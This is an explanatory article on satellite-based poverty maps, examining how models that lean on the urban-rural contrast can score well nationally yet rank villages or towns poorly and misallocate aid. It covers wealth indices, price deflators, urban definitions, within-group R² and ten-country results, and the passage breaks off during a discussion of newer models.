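# Unfair allocation from models that use urbanisation as a proxy for wealth

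## How a poverty map comes to depend on urbanisation

A poverty map estimates how poor or well off people are in each small area of a country, down to a ward, a village or a grid square. Governments and aid agencies use such maps to decide where money should go. Over the past decade, researchers have made many of them by training a statistical model to predict wealth from satellite images, and across a whole country the predictions often come close to what household surveys find. Some of that accuracy comes from the fact that towns are richer on average than the countryside and easy to distinguish from it in satellite images. A map that relies heavily on this contrast can rank a poor city neighbourhood too high in wealth or a fairly prosperous village too low, and so misdirect aid.

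A model's target is the quantity it should predict, here the wealth or poverty of a place. A proxy is something easy to observe that correlates with the target, here urbanisation, meaning whether, or how far, the place is urban. Ground truth is the survey or census measurement that researchers check the predictions against. For a village in Nigeria, the target is how well off its households are, the ground truth is the average that interviewers recorded there, and a proxy is the built-up share of its land.

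### Why programmes turn to predictions

A government that can afford to help the poorest fifth of its wards would need a wealth measurement for every ward to pick them directly, but surveys cover only some. A main source in poorer countries is the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), a programme of household interviews that began in 1984 and has worked in more than 90 countries. Smythe and Blumenstock (2022) report in *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* that the latest DHS had reached 13.8 per cent of small administrative units in Nigeria, 16.1 per cent in Indonesia and 32.0 per cent in Peru. Wider coverage is expensive. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poverty Mapping*, put the cost of an annual DHS in a single country at US$1.5 to 2 million. The government could instead choose among whole states, for which the sample is large enough, but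 it would then pay prosperous wards in poor states and miss poor wards in prosperous ones.

Models predict wealth in places the surveys did not reach. In Nigeria, Smythe and Blumenstock compared a satellite-based map with a separate survey that was not used to build it. The correlation was 0.76 in wards without DHS interviews, almost the same as the 0.77 across all wards. In January 2021 the Nigerian government chose this approach to extend cash transfers to the urban poor. Togo used a similar map when it expanded its COVID-19 cash programme, Novissi, beyond the capital region. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) reports that the map was used to find the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest administrative units. A second model, fitted to mobile phone records, then ranked the people within them.

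*Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, 2023) reports that such maps have also guided social assistance in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Malawi. Malawi's programme, like Nigeria's, paid people in towns. Every candidate place in such a programme is urban, so the difference between town and country doesn't help in choosing among them.

Demand for predictions is likely to grow, because funding for the surveys has become less secure. In early 2025 the United States ended its support for the DHS and cancelled a contract of about US$237 million that was due to run to 2029. Abdel Ghany (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee in *Written evidence* that this affected about 60 planned surveys. The programme survived in reduced form. A Gates Foundation grant of US$39 million, with US$4 million from Bloomberg Philanthropies, keeps the archive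 open and pays for interrupted surveys in fewer than 15 priority countries. The grant ends in June 2028.

DHS data collection has continued, although Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) thought it unlikely that anyone would collect new data in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026), an account of a meeting of demographers in May, reports six new datasets in six months and 15 surveys under way. In July, the DHS Program listed new data for Nigeria and Togo among its upcoming releases. But at the end of August 2026, Abdel Ghany knew of no secured funding after the Gates grant and no clear governance structure for the programme.

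National statistical offices are short of money too. *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems* (2025), by the Task Force on Sustainable Demographic and Health Statistics through Surveys, describes a United Nations questionnaire in which 45 of 65 offices reported cuts since January 2025. The cuts affected 181 surveys, of which the offices cancelled about one in six and delayed about three in ten. Nearly half of the offices approached never replied, so the figures are only indicative. Just over half of the offices with cuts had begun or planned to make more use of administrative records and other non-traditional data. Having fewer surveys makes predictions more attractive, but it also leaves fewer places with the ground truth needed to check whether the predictions are as good for towns as for villages.

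### From survey to ranking

Researchers make satellite-based poverty maps in much the same sequence of steps, and Aiken and colleagues use a simple version of it in their ten-country study.

A poverty map starts with the places that interviewers have visited. The DHS rounds in the study each covered 20,000 to 60,000 households in 1,000 to 5,000 clusters, each roughly a village or an urban neighbourhood. Interviewers record each household's possessions and living conditions, and analysts combine the answers into a wealth index. One such index, the International Wealth Index, runs from 0 for a household with none of the listed assets to 100 for a household with all of them. The list includes a television, a car, a flush toilet and three or more rooms. The average over a cluster's households is the ground truth for that place.

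Next, software turns the satellite images of each place into a row of numbers, called image features. Aiken and colleagues took 4,000 features from MOSAIKS, which passes random filters over the image and records the response to each. This step uses no wealth data. The DHS shifts the published position of every cluster by up to 2 kilometres in towns and 5 in the countryside, so the features have to describe the whole surrounding area.

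Then comes a regression, fitted on places that have both ground truth and images. Write y_i for the measured wealth of place i, x_i for its features and β for the weights on the features. Ridge regression, the method in this study, picks the weights that minimise

Σ (y_i − x_i·β)² + λ Σ β_j²

The first sum is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, which would let the model fit chance patterns in the sample, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Aiken and colleagues fitted the model on three quarters of the places and kept the remaining quarter for testing.

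Once the weights are fixed, the model can predict the wealth of any place that has an image, whether or not it was surveyed. The programme then ranks all places by predicted wealth and, in the simplest design, gives aid only to the lowest 20 per cent. Because only the order matters at this step, adding ten points to every prediction would not change who gets aid. If only the towns' predictions rose by ten points, however, many towns could move out of the lowest 20 per cent and other places could take their place.

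Newer systems differ mainly in the middle of the sequence. In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) train a neural network on series of night-light images and images from the Landsat earth-observation satellites for roughly 70,000 African neighbourhoods. In *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) train theirs on three million pairs of Landsat images without any wealth data, then fit it to surveys. In Malawi, starting from an old census, they needed only 144 newly surveyed places to match the performance of rival models that used the full survey.

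### R², rank correlation and recall

Three scores are very common in this literature, and a made-up example shows how they can diverge. In it, five villages have known wealth index values of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, and five towns have values of 35, 45, 50, 55 and 65. A crude model predicts 20 for every village and 50 for every town.

R² is the share of variance explained:

R² = 1 − Σ (y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ (y_i − ȳ)²

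Here ŷ_i is the prediction for place i and ȳ is the average of all places. In the example, the squared errors add up to 750 and the squared distances from the average add up to 3,000, so R² is 0.75. Predicting the average everywhere would give an R² of 0, and worse predictions would give a negative R². Old ground truth can do worse than the average. In Mozambique, Zheng and colleagues found that wealth in an earlier census predicted wealth in the later one with an R² of −0.71.

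Pettersson and colleagues point out that R² measures accuracy relative to guessing the average for every place, so a model can have a high R² and still make large errors. Their model reaches 0.75 on real data, near the top of the 0.56 to 0.76 range they collected from recent papers. Yet an interval around one of its predictions typically has to be 28.7 points wide to contain the true index nine times in ten. For an average place, that interval runs from households with few durable goods to households with televisions and refrigerators.

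Rank correlation, usually Spearman's ρ, compares the order of the predictions with the order of the ground truth. A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The crude model scores 0.87 because it puts every village below every town.

Recall is the share of the truly poorest places that a programme selects. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) writes it as |Ŝ ∩ S*| / k, where S* is the set of the k poorest places and Ŝ is the set of k places selected. Suppose a programme has aid for two of the ten places. The two poorest are the villages at 10 and 15, but the crude model gives all five villages the same score, so the programme must draw two of them by lot. Its recall is 40 per cent on average.

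A model whose only input is an urban or rural label can therefore reach an R² of 0.75, even though it has no accuracy within either group (when scored among villages only, or towns only). Actual maps use far more information than this label, but the overall R² does not measure how much the extra information improves their predictions.

### Why the model picks up urbanisation

The crude model predicts the average of each of its two groups, and with the input it has, no other pair of numbers gives a smaller squared error. More generally, the prediction that minimises squared error is the average of the target among all places with the same features. This rule does not distinguish the causes of wealth from things that merely accompany it. A feature gets weight if it lowers the error, and where towns are richer, any feature that marks a town lowers the error a lot. Pettersson and colleagues replace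 squared error with another measure of fit, but the same logic applies.

Towns are easy to see in satellite images because roofs, tarmac and street lamps differ from crops and bare soil in the light they reflect or emit, across many pixels at once. Wages, savings and debts are not visible in this way. When Zheng and colleagues displayed their model's internal features as pictures, urban structures, road networks and farmland stood out clearly from the natural background. They showed only two sites, and the pictures don't measure how much each feature contributes to the prediction, but they do indicate what information is available to the regression. Night-light images are coarser, with pixels about 500 metres wide, and in the poorest regions the light is often dim and nearly uniform. They therefore distinguish a lit town from dark country much better than one dark village from another.

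Aiken and colleagues found that the MOSAIKS features differed between urban and rural places before they had fitted anything to wealth. Two rural places had much more similar features than a rural place and an urban one. Urban and rural places also differed visibly when plotted along the two directions in which the features varied most, which held 90 to 98 per cent of all the variation in the 4,000 features. Ridge regression favours strong contrasts like this one over fainter ones. It multiplies the contribution of each direction by d² / (d² + λ), where d² is the amount of variation along it. The factor is close to 1 for a strong contrast and smaller for faint differences, of the kind that might distinguish a poor suburb from a comfortable one. How much smaller depends on λ, which the researchers tune on the data.

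The same arithmetic pulls predictions towards the average. Pettersson and colleagues (2025) imagine a model given an image that points to an index of 80, when its training data contain one such place and thousands near 70. Predicting a value closer to 70 lowers the expected error. As a result, predictions tend to be too high for poor places and too low for rich ones, a pattern called regression to the mean.

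Urbanisation is still useful for predicting wealth, and a model that ignored it would usually do worse. Guanghua Chi and colleagues built a wealth map of 135 countries that Nigeria and Togo both used. In ICTworks' *Please Use Accurate Poverty Maps in Humanitarian Relief Programs* (2021), they acknowledged that much of their model's performance came from distinguishing urban from rural areas, although it could also detect differences in wealth within each. Single proxies also differ in how well they identify poor areas. In Sri Lanka, Algama and colleagues ranked small administrative divisions by night lights alone and identified 45 per cent of the poorest quarter, against 25 per cent for a random draw. Ranking by population density did worse than random. Their best model, which combined phone and satellite data, identified 83 per cent.

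### When the target is itself a proxy

The Sri Lankan model's inputs include proxies: night lights, distance to roads and urban extent. The quantity a model predicts can also be a proxy. Algama and colleagues trained their model on an index of assets and housing from the 2012 census. For many programmes, consumption, which is what a household spends or uses up, matters more. The index identified 17 of the 25 larger divisions with the worst consumption poverty, so a model that reproduced it perfectly would still miss the other eight. Both measures draw on the same census, so the index might well agree less with a fully independent measure.

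Togo is a second case. A phone survey was the only practical way to collect data for the rural programme, but it was too short to measure consumption. Aiken and colleagues therefore used a proxy means test, a score built from a limited set of household characteristics, as their ground truth. The score captured about 48 per cent of the variation in consumption.

The two problems need different checks. Comparing predictions with ground truth can expose a model that relies too heavily on urbanisation as an input, but it cannot expose a fault in the ground truth, because researchers use the same measurements to train the model and to evaluate it. If a wealth index counts goods that are common in towns for reasons other than wealth, the map will rank towns too high and still score well.

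## Checking whether the measure of poverty already favours towns

The first check is of the survey measure itself, before any model is used. If a wealth index makes town households look better off than their spending shows, a programme that picks the poorest places will give towns too little aid.

### How a wealth index works

The DHS Program's index draws on possessions, building materials, water supply and toilets, which interviewers can record much faster than a household's spending. As documentation in the World Bank's microdata library describes, software recodes the answers into yes-or-no items and then runs a principal components analysis, which gives every item a weight. The score of household h is

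W_h = Σ w_j (a_hj − p_j) / s_j

Here a_hj is 1 if household h has item j and 0 if it doesn't, p_j is the share of households that have the item, and s_j is the item's standard deviation. The weights w_j maximise the variance of the scores across households, subject to the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Items that tend to occur in the same households get large weights.

This calculation doesn't use income or spending. Analysts treat the score as a measure of wealth because richer households usually own more of the listed items. But items can also occur together because the same streets have a power line, a water main and a sewer.

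In a made-up country, half the households live in towns. Electricity, piped water and a flush toilet each reach 80 per cent of town households and 10 per cent of rural ones. Within each group, households have each item at random, independently of the other items and of spending. The correlation between any two items is still about 0.5, because all three are more common in towns. The first principal component gives the items equal weights and accounts for two thirds of their total variation, so it would normally look like a good wealth index. But it ranks town households far above rural ones even if both groups spend the same.

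The items in real indices do depend on wealth, so those indices are better than this one, but mains electricity still favours towns. A farmer beyond the grid has no connection, however prosperous, and so probably has no refrigerator. A poor family renting a room in town may have the landlord's electricity and water.

Other items indicate different levels of wealth in towns and in the countryside, so a single weight per item cannot fit both. PSI's *Wealth Quintile Guide* (2020) says that a bicycle owner in urban Rwanda may be more likely to be relatively poor than relatively wealthy. Owning livestock can be a sign of a well-off household in rural India but is a poor measure of wealth in Indian cities.

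### Separate indices for town and country

The DHS Program took up this problem in 2008. Rutstein (2008), in *The DHS Wealth Index*, worked out a method with separate urban and rural indices, using surveys from Bolivia and Zambia. Analysts first compute a common score for all households from items that have a similar meaning in both settings. They then compute an urban score U from the items that suit towns and a rural score R from those that suit the countryside, so that livestock, for example, can count in villages only. U and R have different scales, so a regression of the common score on each of them converts both to a single scale:

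urban household: a_u + b_u · U_h
rural household: a_r + b_r · R_h

The resulting composite index can rank all households in a country together. It should separate poor rural households from slightly less poor ones better than a single index does, because it can use more of the differences between them.

Rutstein's method can reorder households within urban and rural areas, but it does not change the average gap between them. A regression with an intercept reproduces the average of the quantity it is fitted to, so the composite has the same urban and rural averages as the common score. The gap therefore depends entirely on the common items. If mains electricity is one of them, it still affects the gap.

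*The wealth index as a measure of socio-economic position* compared ways of building the index and found that building a separate one for each area had little effect on the final result. The index agreed less closely with consumption in rural areas, whichever method was used. *Issues in the construction of wealth indices* (2008) found that the choice of items affected the index more than the method of weighting them. Someone who suspects a bias towards towns should therefore check the list of items before the statistics. A simple test is to rebuild the index without electricity, piped water and sewerage and see how far towns fall in the ranking.

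### Spending at local prices

The main alternative to a wealth index is consumption, but the two measures often differ on who is poor. Their rank correlation averages about 0.55 across published comparisons. The gap between town and country can also look wider in a wealth index than in consumption.

Consumption has an urban tilt of its own unless analysts correct it for prices. Nakamura, Combes and colleagues (2023), in *Where Is Poverty Concentrated?*, set out the correction that the World Bank's method uses:

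real spending = nominal spending / π

The spatial deflator π is the local cost of living relative to a national level of 1. Suppose a town household spends 120 a month where π is 1.25, and a village household spends 90 where π is 0.9. Dividing by π gives real spending of 96 for the town household and 100 for the village household, so the town household is slightly poorer even though it spends a third more money.

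Much depends on whether π includes housing. Rents vary more from place to place than most prices do, yet deflators often leave them out, which makes town households look better off than they are. But Nakamura and colleagues also note that part of a high urban rent pays for better surroundings and access to basic services, which improve people's lives, and that it is unclear how to credit a household with that benefit. A deflator with full rents could therefore make towns look too poor.

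In some countries the correction isn't possible. The IGC, a research centre that works on economic growth in poorer countries, found higher wages and consumption in urban Rwanda but could not adjust them for price differences because it lacked the data to compare prices.

Correcting for prices narrows the gap between town and country but usually doesn't reverse it. Nakamura and colleagues adjusted household budget surveys from 16 Sub-Saharan countries for price differences. Living costs were higher in urban areas, especially dense ones, but the urban poverty rate was still lower than the rural rate in every country. The urban advantage was large in dense cities and much smaller in low-density urban areas.

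A newer World Bank study of 13 Sub-Saharan countries found that real spending in average-size towns was 10 per cent lower than in rural areas and the poverty rate was 4.6 percentage points higher. *Sub-Saharan Towns Poorer Than Countryside* (Mann, 2026) reported these figures in November, and their likely source is the Bank's *Sub-Saharan Africa's Urban Awakening*, released in October. According to RNA News' *Sub-Saharan Africa’s Growing Cities Offer Path to Millions of New Jobs* (2026), *Urban Awakening* also finds that urban households spend considerably more per adult than equally educated rural ones. Both findings can be true, because large cities can raise the urban average while average-size towns lag behind.

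Ferré, Ferreira and Lanjouw (2010), in *The Inverse Relationship between Poverty and City Size in Selected Developing Countries*, studied eight countries, including Brazil, Kenya and Sri Lanka. They found that poverty was more widespread and deeper in small towns than in large cities, and that most of the urban poor lived in medium-sized or smaller towns. They did not adjust for differences in living costs between cities of different sizes. If large cities are more expensive, their advantage over small towns is smaller than it appears.

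By other measures, small African towns do well. The OECD finds small cities "well ahead of rural areas" on outcomes that include services and infrastructure. For most outcomes, the gap between rural areas and cities of under 50,000 people is larger than the gap between those small cities and cities of over a million. An index based on taps and power lines will tend to rank a small town above the villages around it, while a measure of real spending can rank the same town below them. The studies cover different countries and define towns differently, so this contrast is only suggestive. Still, the choice of target probably matters most for ordinary towns that have electricity but little money.

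### What counts as a town

Before using the 10 per cent figure, a programme should check which places the Bank counted as towns and whether its deflator included rent. Either could change the size of the gap, though the effect of how it defined towns is less obvious.

Each country has its own definition of urban. Most set a minimum population, and some add density, infrastructure or the structure of the local economy. Many have no explicit criteria. The DHS takes its urban and rural labels from these national definitions, so similar settlements could be labelled urban in one country's survey and rural in another's.

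The Degree of Urbanisation replaces them with one rule for all countries. It starts from a grid of one-kilometre squares with an estimated population for each. A city is a group of adjoining squares that each have at least 1,500 inhabitants and together have at least 50,000. Towns and suburbs are groups outside the cities with at least 300 inhabitants per square and 5,000 in total. Everything else is rural. The United Nations Statistical Commission endorsed the method for international comparisons in March 2020 (Combes, Moellerherm and colleagues, 2023, an earlier version of *Where is Poverty Concentrated?*).

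Other harmonised definitions separate urban from rural areas differently. The dartboard method compares each place with its own country's population distribution instead of a fixed threshold. IIED's *Measuring small towns* gives the definition of an urban centre in Africapolis, a database of African settlements, as a continuous built-up area with under 200 metres between buildings and at least 10,000 inhabitants. By that definition, towns of up to 100,000 people make up 90 per cent of all urban centres in Sub-Saharan Africa.

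Official labels often miss urban places in the region. Gorin, Nakamura and Roberts used the dartboard method and found urbanisation rates that often exceeded the official ones. When Nakamura and colleagues replaced official labels with either harmonised method, the urban poverty rate rose in most countries. The split of poor people between town and country changed more. By official definitions, more than 80 per cent of poor people were rural in 13 of the 16 countries. That number fell to 8 with the Degree of Urbanisation and to 2 with the dartboard method, although only the classification of places had changed. The gap between town and country therefore depends partly on where the boundary is drawn, and an audit that uses official labels depends on the official boundary.

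For an audit, the main benefit of the harmonised method is its middle category. A two-way label averages ordinary towns with the capital, so a large city can completely hide how the towns differ from it. One drawback is that the method relies on population grids, which are commonly built using satellite images of buildings to estimate where people live. Its label may therefore match a poverty map's inputs more closely than an official label would, so the comparison is worth running with both.

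### The health-care algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known case of a biased target comes from American hospitals, where researchers had two measures of need for the same people and could compare the results of using each. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that picked patients for a programme of extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses, meant for people with complex health needs. The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its target was a patient's total medical cost in the coming year, which insurance records already contained.

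The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients with a risk score above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for consideration by the programme. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients were also sicker at the same score on measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar, so the difference did not come only from how doctors recorded diagnoses.

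Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so an audit that compared predicted cost with actual cost would have found little wrong with the algorithm. But cost understated illness among Black patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, they cost on average $1,801 a year less than White patients, partly because people with less access to care use less of it.

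Obermeyer and colleagues then used a simulation to estimate the effect of this bias. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They also trained new models on the same kind of data, keeping the inputs the same but changing the target. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The model that predicted chronic conditions was only moderately worse than the cost model at finding expensive patients.

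The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

Here, cost corresponds to the wealth index and illness to real spending. The parallel is imperfect because illness was plainly closer than cost to the programme's purpose, whereas a wealth index is easier to justify as a target in its own right. Electricity and clean water are part of a good life, and the DHS Program describes its index as a measure of a household's cumulative living standard. The index may be the better target for a programme that extends basic services, but real spending is closer to the need when cash transfers are meant to help people afford food.

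### Comparing the gap under two measures

Anyone checking a poverty map can make the same kind of comparison before looking at the map's predictions. The comparison requires a survey that records both possessions and spending for the same households. This will usually be a household budget survey, because the DHS has no spending data.

1. Build an asset index from the survey, with items as close as possible to those in the map's target. Compute real spending per person for the same households.
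2. Label every place as urban or rural by the official definition. Where the survey gives locations, also label it as city, town or rural by the Degree of Urbanisation.
3. Average both measures over each place. Take the poorest fifth of places by assets and the poorest fifth by real spending, and work out what share of each is urban. These shares are comparable, whereas index points and money are not.
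4. Repeat the comparison with and without rent in the deflator, and with and without electricity, piped water and sewerage in the index.

Suppose 15 per cent of the poorest places are urban when poverty is measured by assets, and 25 per cent when it is measured by spending. A model that predicted the asset index perfectly would then give towns a share of the programme 10 percentage points lower than a ranking by spending would.

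Some of this difference may be noise. Households misremember what they spent, and random error pulls the urban share of the poorest fifth towards the urban share of all places. Averaging across households in each place reduces this error but doesn't remove it, since a survey may interview only a dozen or so households per place. Repeating step 3 on random resamples of the places gives a range for the difference. If the range is narrow and close to zero, the asset index can serve as ground truth for the audit. If the difference is large in every version of step 4, the programme has to choose its measure of poverty before it can judge any map.

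## Checking what a high accuracy score measures

Once a programme has chosen its measure of poverty, it can check how well a map predicts that measure. Developers usually report one accuracy score for the whole country. That score can be high even when the map can't rank one village against another, as with the crude model of five villages and five towns.

### Splitting the variance

The total variance of wealth divides into a part that lies between urban and rural places and a part that lies within each group. Take a place i in group g, where g is either urban or rural. Write μ for the national average and μ_g for the average of the group. The distance of the place from the national average is then the sum of two distances:

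y_i − μ = (y_i − μ_g) + (μ_g − μ)

Squaring both sides and averaging over all places gives the squares of the two distances plus a cross term. The cross term is zero, because within each group the distances from the group's own average cancel out. That leaves

σ² = Σ p_g σ_g² + Σ p_g (μ_g − μ)²

Here p_g is the share of places in group g and σ_g² is the variance within that group. The left-hand sum is the within-group variance and the right-hand sum is the between-group variance. For two groups whose averages are d apart, the between-group variance simplifies to p(1 − p)d², where p is the rural share.

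Suppose that 60 per cent of places are rural and 40 per cent urban, that the urban average is 1.58 higher, and that the standard deviation is 0.63 in both groups. The between-group variance is 0.6 × 0.4 × 1.58², or about 0.60. The within-group variance is 0.63², or about 0.40, so the total is about 1. The between-group share, B, is therefore about 0.60.

A model whose only input is the urban label predicts each group's average. It explains all of the between-group variance and none of the within-group variance, so its R² equals B, which is 0.60 here. Two of the eight recent papers that Pettersson and colleagues compared have a lower score, 0.56, although on different data. One is Chi and colleagues' 135-country map.

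The same split gives a measure of within-group accuracy. Let E be a map's mean squared error over all places. The overall R² compares E with the total variance. Comparing it with the within-group variance instead gives

R²_within = 1 − E / σ²_within = 1 − (1 − R²) / (1 − B)

This is 0 when the map does no better than the label and 1 when the map is perfect. Anyone who knows a map's overall R² and the between-group share can calculate it, even if the developers never tested towns and villages separately.

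B also depends on how many places of each kind there are. If 90 per cent of places in the example were rural, with the same averages and the same spread, B would fall from 0.60 to 0.36. A typical town and a typical village would differ by just as much, but the difference would contribute less to the score because there would be fewer towns.

### What the label alone can find

Suppose the country in the example has 1,000 places and money to help 200 of them. If wealth follows a bell curve within each group, 199 of the 200 poorest places are rural. The label-only model gives all 600 villages the same score, so the programme has to choose 200 of them by lottery. Each village has a one-in-three chance of being chosen. Although the model's rank correlation is about 0.78, the programme reaches only about 66 of the 200 poorest places. A lottery among all 1,000 places would reach 40 on average.

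If the model had some ability to rank places of the same kind, with an R²_within of 0.25, its overall R² would rise from 0.60 to 0.70. If its errors also followed a bell curve, it would find about 110 of the 200 poorest places instead of 66. A difference in R² that looks minor can therefore matter a great deal to a programme that has to choose among villages.

### Results from ten countries

Aiken and colleagues measured accuracy in ten countries, both across each whole country and separately within its urban and rural places. They used ridge regression on MOSAIKS image features and averaged the results over 100 random splits into training and test places. The rank correlation between predicted and true wealth ranged from 0.71 to 0.83 across whole countries, from 0.51 to 0.74 among urban places, and from 0.40 to 0.82 among rural places. In every country, the correlation for at least one of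 the two groups was more than 0.09 below the national figure.

Predictions were more accurate among urban places in Colombia, Peru and the United States, and among rural places in the other seven countries. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model will be less accurate among rural places.

The researchers also simulated programmes that select the poorest fifth of places. Recall was 54 to 71 per cent for programmes covering the whole country, 46 to 65 per cent for those covering only urban places and 38 to 73 per cent for those covering only rural ones. Random selection would give 20 per cent. Even the weakest map was therefore much better than chance within urban or rural places, so the features hold some information about wealth besides the urban label.

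Their published figures are also enough to split the variance for each country. Squaring the correlation between wealth and the urban label gives the R² of the label alone, and the formula above then gives R²_within. The second-to-last column compares true wealth with predicted wealth, and the last column compares true wealth with a prediction, made from the same images, of whether the place is urban.

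| Country | R² of the map | R² of the label alone | R²_within | Rank correlation, predicted wealth | Rank correlation, predicted "urban" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Honduras | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| India | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Indonesia | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Kenya | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
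| Mexico | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Nigeria | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Peru | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Philippines | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| United States | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

Honduras and Mexico have the same overall R² and almost the same rank correlation, but the Mexican map explains more than half of the variance within groups (R²_within) and the Honduran map only about a fifth. In Indonesia, the official label alone could give an R² of 0.52, and the map reaches 0.58. These values are rough because the inputs are rounded and vary between splits. For Honduras, that variation could easily move R²_within by 0.1 in either direction, which is still much less than the difference from Mexico.

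R²_within can also look worse than the rank correlations within groups. It is lower when a map puts all towns somewhat too low, even if their order is right. And the image model doesn't receive the official label, so part of its error comes from mistaking towns for villages.

India shows how the mix of urban and rural places affects the share of variance that the label explains. About 94 per cent of its places in the study are rural, and the label explains only 12 per cent of the variance. The standardised gap, which is the difference between the urban and rural averages divided by the spread within each group, is about 1.6. In Mexico the gap is only about 1.2, although the label explains more than twice as much of the variance.

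In 2020, Christopher Yeh and colleagues tested accuracy within urban and rural areas, using places pooled from several African countries. Aiken and colleagues describe their test as a systematic replication of that analysis. Yeh and colleagues' model was a neural network that used Landsat and night-light images. Pettersson and colleagues list its overall R² as 0.67. Pooling countries makes such a figure harder to interpret, because a model can also raise its R² by distinguishing richer countries from poorer ones.

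### Does the fall show reliance on urbanisation?

Accuracy would be lower within groups than overall even if a map didn't use urbanisation at all. Wealth varies less among villages than across a whole country, so an error of the same size distorts the ranking of villages more. The formula for R²_within contains only the overall R² and B, so a map with random errors would get the same value as one that relied heavily on the urban contrast, if the errors were equally large.

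The cause makes no difference to a programme that works only in towns, because its recall will be low either way. But finding out what the model has learned requires other evidence.

Aiken and colleagues tested how much of a wealth model's accuracy could come from detecting urbanisation by training a second model to predict the urban label from the same images. Outside India and the United States, ranking places by their predicted chance of being urban gave a rank correlation with wealth that was 0.07 to 0.26 lower than the wealth model's. In Honduras and Indonesia, where the difference was only 0.07, the model trained without wealth data ranked places by wealth almost as well as the one trained to do so.

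In Nigeria, the predicted chance of being urban had a rank correlation of 0.72 with wealth, compared with 0.58 for the official urban or rural label. This is probably because the prediction varies by degree, so it can rank a village with a paved main street above one without, even though both have the same label. If so, some of a map's accuracy within rural Nigeria may also come from how built-up places are, and splitting the data by official label understates how much the model relies on urbanisation.

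Across countries, overall accuracy tended to be higher where wealth and urbanisation were more closely correlated. Accuracy within urban or rural areas did not follow this trend, and may even have been lower in those countries. We would expect this pattern if the difference between urban and rural areas accounts for much of the national score, but with only ten countries the evidence is suggestive at best.

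None of this proves that the wealth model works by recognising towns. Two models can produce similar rankings from different features, and good roads may indicate both a town and a rich place. The authors describe reliance on urbanisation only as a possibility that the data point to. Comparing the spread of predictions between and within groups is another way to look for such reliance, and it needs no ground truth.

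### Errors in the ground truth

Surveys estimate each place's wealth from a small sample of households, so the ground truth contains errors. These errors lower a map's score, especially within groups. Suppose sampling error accounts for 0.10 of the total variance of 1 in the made-up country, all of it within groups. A map that predicted true wealth perfectly would then have an overall R² of 0.90 but an R²_within of 0.75.

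Some of the low values in the ten-country results may therefore be due more to sampling error in the surveys than to errors in the maps. In Mexico, which has the highest R²_within, the survey covered 2.8 million households in 2,446 municipalities, an average of more than 1,100 per municipality. The DHS clusters in Honduras and Indonesia have far smaller samples. But Nigeria also relies on DHS clusters and has the second-highest value, so sampling error can't be the whole explanation.

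Corral, Henderson and Segovia (2025) examined this way of validating maps in *Poverty mapping in the age of machine learning*. They treated the same large Mexican survey as a complete census, which gave them a "true" poverty rate for every municipality. They then drew 500 survey samples from it and estimated poverty from each one, using machine learning and more traditional methods.

The results depended heavily on the data. The World Bank's *Can machine learning help us create a better poverty map?*, a summary by the same three researchers, reports that machine learning using municipal averages from the census rivalled traditional maps, which need census records for individual households. With only publicly available geographic data, the closest match to the usual satellite-based approach, the estimates were not good enough. Corral and colleagues also found that machine learning using only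 this geographic data did no better than traditional methods in simulations of targeting.

They concluded that scores against survey estimates can mislead someone choosing between maps. One reason is that a map's correlation with noisy survey estimates may differ a lot from its correlation with the true values. Another is that the R² and correlations used in this literature don't detect systematic bias, such as poverty rates that are too low everywhere.

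Whether R² misses bias depends on the formula. Some researchers use the squared correlation between predictions and ground truth, often written r², which stays the same if every prediction rises by ten points. The R² defined earlier is based on squared errors and would fall. Zheng and colleagues report an r² of 0.68 and an R² of 0.63 for their Africa-wide model. The difference comes from predictions that are too high or too low on average, or on the wrong scale.

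Even the stricter formula gives only one number for the whole country, so it can't distinguish a map whose errors are scattered evenly from one that overestimates most towns. Corral and colleagues' experiment is a good test because it measures error and bias for each municipality, but few countries have a survey large enough to stand in for a census. Where one exists, an auditor can use it to check how much of a map's apparent weakness within groups comes from noise in the survey.

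### Whether newer models do better within groups

Models have improved since the ten-country study, but the developers of two prominent ones from 2026 don't report accuracy within urban or rural areas.

Besides the Africa-wide score, Zheng and colleagues report an average R² of 0.66 for their model, Tempov, in Kenya, Nigeria and Bangladesh. In Malawi and Mozambique, where they could train on full censuses, Tempov averaged 85 to 87 per cent and 73 to 74 per cent respectively. They don't break any of these figures down by urban and rural places. The Malawian result is so high that the urban-rural label probably can't explain most of it, but checking this would require the between-group share in the census.

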